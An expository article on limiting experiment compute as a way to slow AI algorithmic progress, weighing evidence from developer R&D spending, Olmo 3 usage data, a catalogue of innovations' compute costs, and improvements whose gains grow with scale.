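# Limiting experiment compute as an indirect constraint on algorithmic research

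## The argument for slowing research by limiting compute

Limiting experiment compute is a proposed way to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test methods, rather than to train the model a company releases or to run that model for customers. The proposal addresses a weakness in the simpler idea of forbidding training runs above a certain size. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. Restricting the research directly would be difficult because research is hard to observe. Proponents argue that governments would not need to observe it if they limited experiment compute, because without large experiments researchers could not find better methods, or could not tell that the methods work.

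### Compute and what researchers do with it

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 4 trillion tokens therefore uses about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

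Training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP. The largest training run of known size in a mid-2026 list by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later runs may well be larger, since developers seldom publish their training compute and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At full speed that is 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month, but real training gets perhaps 40% of that, or about 10²¹ FLOP. This is roughly the compute used to train GPT-2. Training Grok 4 in a month would have taken half a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. During 2025, about half of the company's compute went to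 research and training and the other half to serving users.

Researchers use their share for several kinds of experiment, with very different costs:

- An ablation removes or swaps one component of a model, to measure what that component contributes.
- A hyperparameter sweep trains the same model many times under different settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Single runs can be small, but there are many of them.
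- A series of runs of rising size lets researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used such a series to predict the test scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.
- A full-scale confirmation run tries a method at or near the size of the final training run, the one that produces the released model.

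A sweep of 100 runs at 10²⁰ FLOP each uses 10²² FLOP. One confirmation run at 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much compute as a thousand such sweeps. Runs of that size are no longer unusual for the richest developers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that a single site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than twenty times a month.

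### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better methods or better data. The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which it reduces that compute. Suppose an old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain error on unseen text, and the same recipe with better-filtered data needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a gain of 4. If a new rule for adjusting the parameters reduces the compute by a further factor of 1.5, and the two changes do not interfere, the combined gain is 6. A developer can then reach the same error with less compute, or keep using 10²⁴ FLOP and get a model that would have needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old recipe.

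Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated about 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× on updated data. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho raised his own guess to about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, and cautioned that the number could easily change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 9× a year for the models that lead in algorithmic quality, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

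The estimates vary partly because few AI models have both a known training compute and a score on a test that stayed useful for years, so researchers fill the gaps with assumptions in their statistical models. Ho's own 2024 study wrongly assumed that every laboratory was equally good at any given date. The essay for Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this could have inflated the growth rate by up to nine times. Nearly all the estimates also miss much of post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and reasoning, because developers publish little about the resources those stages use.

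They may also be out of date. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this error has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods lower the error, so the figure is not a rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets the acceleration as a one-off in which two years of delayed research and a delayed increase in compute arrived together. That is plausible, and a few months of data cannot rule it out.

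Even the low estimates are a problem for a fixed limit on training runs. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a rule forbids any run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | FLOP needed after two years | Years until the capability fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 2.0 |
| 50× | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents the same calculation in chips. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 required only about 1,000 in 2024. Regulators can lower the limit to keep up, but then they have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the extreme case, in which someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. He thinks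 governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible at that point.

### Counting chips instead of watching researchers

Algorithmic research is hard to monitor directly. Someone who discovers a training method can write it on a page or carry it to another country in memory, and the work behind it looks from outside like any other programming. Barnett suggests that inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, which he thinks is easier because few people can push the frontier forward. But researchers can move to states that refuse to cooperate, and a state that runs no secret program has trouble proving it. Chips are easier to track because they are bulky, a handful of factories make virtually all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, which draw a great deal of electricity. OpenAI disclosed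 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates capacity partly from such disclosures. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of owners who disclose less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, for example, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, and they do not show what the chips are doing. To find out how chips are used, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every job on their chips and let an independent auditor check the totals.

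*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two forms of compute limit. A FLOP cap limits the total operations an actor may use in a given period. The paper's example is 10²¹ FLOP a month, about what one H100 delivers. A hardware cap limits the combined speed, in operations per second, of the chips an actor may own or use. The example given is a cap equal to five H100s.

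Under a FLOP cap, a laboratory may use ten thousand chips as long as it stops after a few minutes. A hardware cap forbids this but does not limit how long the permitted chips run. Five H100s running for a year deliver about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the laboratory may keep running them for a second year. A hardware cap is therefore the greater obstacle to research on spreading one training run across many chips, where a test takes few operations but many machines.

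Both differ from a ceiling on the size of a single training run, which leaves a company free to run any number of experiments below the ceiling. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes both a hard cap on all the compute that an AI company puts into research and development and a progressive tax below the cap, with a ceiling on single runs as a backstop against evasion.

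### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the case for capping experiment compute runs as follows.

1. Researchers find and confirm better methods by experiment.
2. The improvements that matter need experiments above a certain size, or more than a certain number of them.
3. A cap can hold experiments below that size or number.
4. Smaller experiments, more thought, or AI systems that do research cannot make up the loss.

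*Conclusion:* actors under a cap make slower algorithmic progress, even if nobody watches their research.

Barnett's discussion of compute caps starts from the premise that machine learning is an empirical field. Sceptics of a "software intelligence explosion", a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips, share that premise. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the sceptics' view that nobody can work out from first principles which methods will succeed, that experiments take compute, and that past a certain point having more AI researchers to write the code makes no difference. Advocates of a cap rely on the same claim, because if compute holds back a company with a million AI researchers, then taking compute away should hold it back further.

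Much of the dispute is about how large experiments need to be. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls it a key crux whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The answer also affects the design of a cap. A laboratory allowed 10²³ FLOP a month can use its whole allowance on one big test, which is enough if progress depends on the size of the largest experiment. If progress depends instead on the number of attempts, because most ideas fail, the same allowance covers a thousand tests at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the laboratory has to choose them with care. A cap on total operations forces laboratories to trade size against number, while a ceiling on single runs limits only size.

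Whether anything can stand in for lost experiments is where the argument is most open to attack. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a formal model with no substitute at all:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up as experiment compute grows, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ were 0.5, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would immediately make progress about three times slower. Freezing E would slow progress more gradually. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, which shrinks as A rises if E is fixed. With β equal to 1, it halves every time efficiency doubles. On this model, developers have kept progress exponential only by using more and more experiment compute, so a cap would make progress slower than exponential.

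The formula omits labour. The paper justifies this as a plausible assumption that keeps the mathematics simple. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it is not evidence that labour cannot help, and there is some evidence that it can. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that additional AI labour has already sped up research about twofold without running into a shortage of compute, though he thinks a shortage could still appear later. Forethought also disputes the sceptics' view after setting it out.

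The conclusion is only that progress slows, so it can hold even if the fourth premise is partly false. If cleverness recovers half of the progress lost to a cap, the other half is still a slowdown. A policy meant to delay progress by a particular number of years depends far more on how true the premise is. Larsen and Dean, for instance, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute would cause a one-year delay, and that estimate depends directly on how well labour replaces experiments.

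### Discovering, confirming and exploiting an improvement

"Research needs compute" can mean that researchers need it to discover an idea, to confirm that the idea works in large models, or to exploit it by training a model big enough to benefit. The argument for caps often doesn't distinguish between these, though they can require amounts of compute that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Discovering a new method can take little compute. The essay for Epoch AI gives two examples, training on human feedback and training models to reason at length before they answer. Both would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, but people thought of them, or could have, while working with small models.

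Confirming an idea takes more compute, because a good result on a small model may not hold in larger ones. Alex Paino, who worked on the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This step is easy to overlook in the published record. Barnett, who catalogued 36 innovations and the compute used to develop each, notes that his figures mostly cover the research that introduced an idea and may leave out later work that showed it held up in larger models.

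Exploiting a method can take a large final training run even when the method is public and nobody doubts that it works. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used in training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique worth 1.1× in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× in a run of 10²⁵. The difference may be much larger in measured cases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that moving to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from the previous design was worth 352× at the scale of training in 2023. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress it examined might come to only 20×, so a laboratory with very little compute can understand the transformer fully and still gain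 little from it. The 352× figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, so its exact size is unreliable, but it is clear enough that the gain grows with scale.

The effect of a cap on experiments depends on which of these steps requires a lot of compute. If confirmation does, a laboratory under the cap accumulates ideas without being able to tell which ones work. If only exploitation does, the cap adds little to an ordinary limit on final training runs, because researchers can keep finding and confirming improvements for models they are not allowed to train. If that limit is later lifted, they can apply all of those improvements at once.

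It is also hard to protect a limit on training runs by capping experiments. An algorithmic improvement weakens a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP only if it works in runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or less, and a researcher can confirm that it does with a run of that size. To prevent such improvements, a cap would have to hold a laboratory's whole experimental budget well below the compute that the law still permits for a single training run.

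## How much compute research has used

A cap on experiment compute slows research only if it is lower than what research needs. The two main sources of evidence about that need seem to conflict. AI companies spend most of their research and development (R&D) compute on work other than final training runs, which suggests that research needs a lot. But many of the papers that introduced today's standard methods describe experiments that took less compute in total than training GPT-2.

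### What developers spend

OpenAI does not publish a breakdown of its compute costs, but The Information and The New York Times reported on documents the company showed to investors in September 2024. From those reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on compute for serving users and $5 billion on compute for R&D. The $5 billion combines $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research. OpenAI's own figure for research compute was $1 billion, amortized over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two.

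Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values multiply to $130 million and the high values to $1.2 billion. For GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and others, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars. The total for all the models was about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

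The guess about amortization makes little difference to this share, which would fall to about 8% if OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead of two. The cost of GPT-4.5 matters much more, because at $1.2 billion that run alone would be 24% of the total. The investor documents also contained projections for the last quarter of 2024, not final results.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Both had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For the final training runs, Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of training compute and converted them to dollars:

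cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. They assumed 15% to 35% for most training, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from rewards for good attempts. At 25% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and costs a little over $2 million at $2 per chip-hour. They compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for research before it releases the resulting model.

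| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the experiments that led to those models. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because the company disclosed what it paid for outside computing services but not what it spent on its own machines.

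Experiments used only part of the remaining 77% to 90%. Companies also use R&D compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. Some of that work tests methods, but a cap aimed only at experiments might leave much of it unrestricted.

A dollar of research also buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training, because chips in a final training run are busy most of the time, while chips assigned to experiments sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the operations rather than 9.6%, and if it ran at a quarter, about 30%. If MiniMax's other work ran at a quarter, final training would account for more than half of its operations. The conclusion that most R&D compute goes to work other than final training is therefore fairly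 safe for OpenAI in 2024 and less so for MiniMax.

### A measured case

The company figures are estimates by outsiders, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) draws on actual usage data for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. These are open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each in a version that answers directly and a version that reasons at length first. The whole project took 8.34 million H100 hours, of which 82.2% went to development: hyperparameter searches, ablations, tests of data mixtures and failed runs.

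| Stage | Development (thousand H100-hours) | Final runs (thousand H100-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,790 | 1,285 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,419 | 62 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 278 | 21 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 65 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297 | 115 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 6,850 | 1,485 | 82.2% |

Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference optimization, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Final runs in these later stages are short, so even a modest number of trials takes far more compute than the final run. Still, pre-training and mid-training took three quarters of all development hours.

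In an earlier series of models from the same institute, development took about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional stages, each with its own settings to tune. The additional stages explain only part of the increase, because development now takes 68.5% of the compute in pre-training alone. The totals leave out 4.9 million hours on AMD chips at the Frontier supercomputer, which the team used to generate synthetic data.

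Hours have the same weakness as dollars, because an idle chip adds hours but no operations. In the reinforcement learning runs, the chips that adjusted the model's parameters were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to produce the model's attempts. Low utilization in R&D would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in operations than in hours, as Denain and Wu's caveat implies, although Morrison and colleagues suggest it would make the gap even larger. Even if development ran at a quarter of the final runs' utilization, it would still account for just over half of the operations.

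Olmo 3 shows that the pattern is not limited to companies with billions of dollars. But these figures are shares, while a cap would limit absolute amounts. They also don't show whether the compute went to a few large experiments or to thousands of tiny ones.

### What published innovations took

Barnett's catalogue of innovations is better evidence about absolute amounts, because it gives a compute figure for each method. Barnett selected pre-training methods from two open models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and from the earlier models their developers had built on. He included a method only if the developers had used it or cited it as an inspiration, so the list omits heavily cited papers that influenced neither family.

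For each of the 36 methods, he estimated the training compute of every model trained for the paper that introduced the method, including ablations, and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave it. The experiments for the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at 40% utilization could repeat all of them in a little over a day. Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once used the most compute, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, almost ten thousand times as much as the transformer paper.

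Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Eight of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, such as dividing a model among many chips so that each spends less time idle. Since the trained model would come out identical, researchers can test these methods by running a few steps and measuring the speed, without training a full model. But the test may need a lot of chips. One of the papers, on combining several ways of dividing up a model, used hardware equivalent to about 1,500 A100s, the generation before the H100. Another, on a 2014 technique for organizing work inside a chip, needed less than one modern chip. A FLOP cap would hardly have affected either project, but a hardware cap would have stopped the first.

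Among the innovations that did take significant compute, the amount used grew by 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and hardware capacity grew by 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). Computing per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments. The compute used for these innovations still grew only about half as fast as the compute used for frontier training runs, which grew fivefold a year.

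Barnett estimated the effect of a compute cap by counting how many innovations had stayed below it. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

The hardware result rests on less data than the FLOP result, because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and none of those is from 2024. Thirteen of the 23 fall below the limit of eight H100s, and a fourteenth is almost exactly at it. The entries without a hardware figure include large projects such as DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling laws, which used 10²³ FLOP and would have taken eight H100s about a year.

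Both counts also weight all innovations equally. The transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, counts for as much as SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens. The cap would have been more effective than the count implies if the excluded half contained most of the valuable methods, and less effective if it contained minor refinements. Barnett leaves comparing the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain to future work.

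### Why the headline result may be out of date

If the cap is set at 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, 18 of the 36 innovations in the catalogue are at or below it, but none of the eight from 2024 are.

| Date of innovation | Innovations | At or below 10²¹ FLOP | Of which negligible FLOP | Median FLOP of the others in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
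| 2019–2021 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10²³ |

*The median covers every innovation in the period that took more than negligible FLOP, whether or not it fits under the cap.*

The 2024 innovation that used the least compute, a method for balancing the load between parts of a model, took 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP. The other seven each took at least 6.6 × 10²². The "about half" figure therefore averages early years, when almost all innovations fit within the limit, with a final year when none did.

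The change looks even sharper without the 13 methods that Barnett marks as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. Those methods make better use of hardware but mostly do not reduce the operations needed to train a model, so they do little to weaken a limit on training compute. Of the remaining 23, seven of the eight that appeared up to February 2021 fit under 10²¹ FLOP, and none of the 15 that appeared later do.

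Some of this is probably due to how innovations got into the catalogue. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both came out in 2024. A method from 2017 had seven years to spread, so a low-compute idea from a university had time to reach Meta or DeepSeek. A method from 2024 had only months, and the methods a company can adopt that fast are mostly its own. DeepSeek developed five of the eight innovations from 2024, and a sixth is the set of scaling-law experiments that Meta ran for Llama 3. Both companies had enough chips to test at a large scale. The list would also miss any low-compute ideas from 2024 that only later models adopted, and there may well be some. One of the eight is DeepSeek's second test of an older method, fill-in-the-middle, which dates from 2022 and trains a model to supply a missing passage.

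The count also overstates how strict the cap would be, because it uses 10²¹ FLOP as the total for each innovation, whereas Barnett's example of a FLOP cap allows that much every month. A laboratory that saved up its allowance, or ran one long project across several months, could have completed any one of seven further innovations within a year, which would raise the number possible under the cap to 25 of the 36. The other 11, seven of which are from 2024, would each have taken between five and a half and 32 years. Monthly renewal therefore weakens the cap considerably for older innovations but hardly at all for recent ones.

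Barnett projects that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation, excluding those with negligible FLOP, will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will be about 1,000 H100s. These figures are consistent, since 1,000 H100s deliver about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. He accepts that caps at those levels may slow progress. He puts them at 10 to 100 times below frontier training in 2025. The gap is larger for the biggest run of that year, Grok 4, which used about 500 times as much as 10²⁴ FLOP.

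The projection is very sensitive to the growth rate. Over four years, growth of 1.86× a year multiplies the requirement by 12, while 3.38× a year multiplies it by 130. Projecting back from 10²⁴ FLOP at 2.53× a year gives a few times 10²² for 2024, so the innovations Barnett found for that year are already several times above his trend. Requirements may have started to grow faster, or the gap may equally come from counting mainly companies' own work. Eight data points are too few to tell.

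### Compute used and compute required

The two sources are far apart when both are converted to FLOP. The published experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys 2.25 billion hours. Even if the chips averaged only 10% of their peak speed, they performed about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, so one company used roughly 500 times as much compute in one year as the experiments in a decade of papers. On the same assumptions, the figure for MiniMax is about 13 times the catalogue's total, and the figure for Olmo 3's development is somewhat more than 1.5 times. These conversions could be wrong by a factor of several, which is too little to account for the 500-fold difference.

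Part of the gap arises because the catalogue understates the compute that researchers used. Barnett's figures come from papers about ideas that worked, and those papers rarely describe failed attempts. The figures also leave out the earlier research on which each idea depended and most of the later confirmation in larger models. For fill-in-the-middle, the research that introduced it used 6.55 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's test two years later used another 8.64 × 10²² FLOP.

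It also leaves out closed models and post-training. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind work at larger scales than most published research, so their innovations may have taken more compute. It is less clear whether post-training innovations took more or less. Barnett thought in 2025 that post-training experiments might need much less compute than pre-training ones, but warned that this could change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning took 17% of all GPU-hours, mostly for development.

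Barnett notes that his figures are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed. Those researchers were under no cap and had little reason to use less. Someone under a strict cap would train smaller models, stop unpromising runs sooner and perhaps choose different problems. An experiment that took 10²³ FLOP might have produced the same result with 10²².

One way to check how much these errors matter is to assume that every published figure differs from the true requirement by the same factor, then recount how many innovations needed less than 10²¹ FLOP.

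| Compute required, relative to the published experiments | Innovations under the cap (of 36) | Innovations of 2024 under the cap (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 11 | 0 |
| 10 times as much | 14 | 0 |
| The same | 18 | 0 |
| One tenth | 24 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 29 | 3 |

The true factor surely varies from one innovation to another, and the nine innovations that used negligible compute stay under the cap throughout the table. The result for all years together ranges from under a third to four fifths depending on the assumed factor, but the result for 2024 barely changes. Even if researchers could have managed with a hundredth of the compute they used, most of that year's innovations would have exceeded a total allowance of 10²¹ FLOP.

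Spending figures, by contrast, overstate what research requires, possibly by a lot. Developers have been adding compute very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Once a company has rented a large number of chips for a year, leaving them idle saves nothing, so researchers can reasonably run a large experiment where a small one might have been enough, or try ten settings instead of working out which three are most likely to succeed.

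A growing supply of chips can also lower the share of compute that goes to final training runs, even if research needs stay the same. Epoch AI found that growth in training compute had slowed around the time of GPT-5 while companies kept building data centers, which left more compute available relative to the size of training runs. Companies had to use the surplus for something, so the share that went to experiments then is poor evidence of how much experiment compute they could give up.

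Comparing companies might show how much experimentation is avoidable. Denain and Wu reason that a developer behind the frontier can learn from leading companies which methods work, skip many of the failed attempts and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs fits this idea. MiniMax may have learned from a leader through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would be too without its video models. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

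If the catalogue understates use and spending overstates need, the compute required lies somewhere in the wide range between them. Suppose a laboratory wants to develop ten innovations a year, each using as much compute as the median one from 2024, and failures and follow-up work raise the total to ten times the published figure. It would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, which about 1,000 H100s can supply. The R&D share of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 was more than 800 times that, so on these assumptions a cap could remove more than 99% of such a company's research chips and still leave enough for work at that rate.

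The tenfold assumption is invented, however, and large confirmation runs could make it far too low. A single test at 10²⁵ FLOP would use almost the whole annual budget in the example. If a developer needs several such tests before it can trust a new method in its largest models, a cap of 100,000 H100s might already slow it down.

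## Improvements whose benefit grows with scale

Large confirmation runs are worth running only if a method's benefit can change with scale. If a method cut the compute needed to reach a given error by the same factor at every model size, a laboratory could measure that factor once, in a small model, and a cap on experiment compute would hardly hinder its research. The strongest evidence that progress depends on compute therefore comes from improvements whose benefit changes with scale, which may account for most of the efficiency that language models gained in the past decade.

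### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a scale-dependent improvement varies with training compute. Suppose the old method's error at training compute C is a·C^(−α) and the new method's is b·C^(−β). Error here means the part that better training can remove, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponents α and β determine how fast the error falls as compute grows.

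To match a model that the old method trains with compute C, the new method needs an amount C′ that gives the same error:

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β). The gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows as a power of compute.

If α is 0.06, β is 0.08 and b is twice a, the gain is C^0.25 divided by about 5,800, so it grows tenfold each time compute grows 10,000-fold.

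| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute with the new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.17 | 5.8 × 10¹² |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰ | 17 | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²⁴ | 170 | 5.8 × 10²¹ |

A researcher who tried this method at 10¹² FLOP would find it almost six times worse than the old one. The two perform equally well at about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

In the formula, C is the compute used by the old method. A developer usually wants to know the gain when the new method is run on the developer's budget, which is a different number. In the example, the old method would need 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the model that the new method produces with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gain is 960 rather than 170. Published figures use both conventions, so two papers can report different gains "at 10²⁴ FLOP" for the same method without disagreeing.

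### Ablations and scaling runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations had produced the progress that earlier studies measured. In a 2024 study, Ho and his coauthors had inferred a rate of progress from published models, without testing any innovation separately. At that rate, training methods for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

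The team began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
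| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the encoding used in 2017 | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design in the comparison, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer compares the tokens of a passage with one another directly. When the team multiplied the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, they calculated that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but a direct comparison showed it was 7.9 times as efficient. For four of the refinements since 2017, the product was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. To explain the gap, the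 team argues that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part performs worse in a new model than it did in its original one, and ablations therefore exaggerate what each part contributed.

A factor of 7.9 is far smaller than 22,000. To see whether the gains grow with model size, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to about 20 million on the same web text. They treated an error of 1.9 as unavoidable, subtracted it, and fitted a power law to the best result at each amount of compute.

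| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with components from 2017 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the refinements since 2017 are worth a roughly constant factor. The small difference between their exponents, if real, would still double that factor over seven orders of magnitude. The LSTM improves more slowly. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM, estimated from these fits, is about 6× when the transformer trains on 10¹⁵ FLOP, 37× at 10¹⁷ and more than 3,000× at 10²².

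The team found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. A 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most additional compute into larger models. Later researchers traced that rule to flaws in small experiments, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study replaced it with one that increases model size and text equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this switch using Chinchilla's formula, without new experiments. Their expression gives only 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but 3.4× at 10²² and about 7× at 10²³.

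Finally, they extrapolated everything to the frontier compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP on the trend line they used. That is well below the year's largest runs because the line covers notable models in general. The latest version of the paper gives gains of 352× for the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× for rebalancing model size and data, and 2.6× for everything else, or about 3,360× in total. Because gains multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on that measure.

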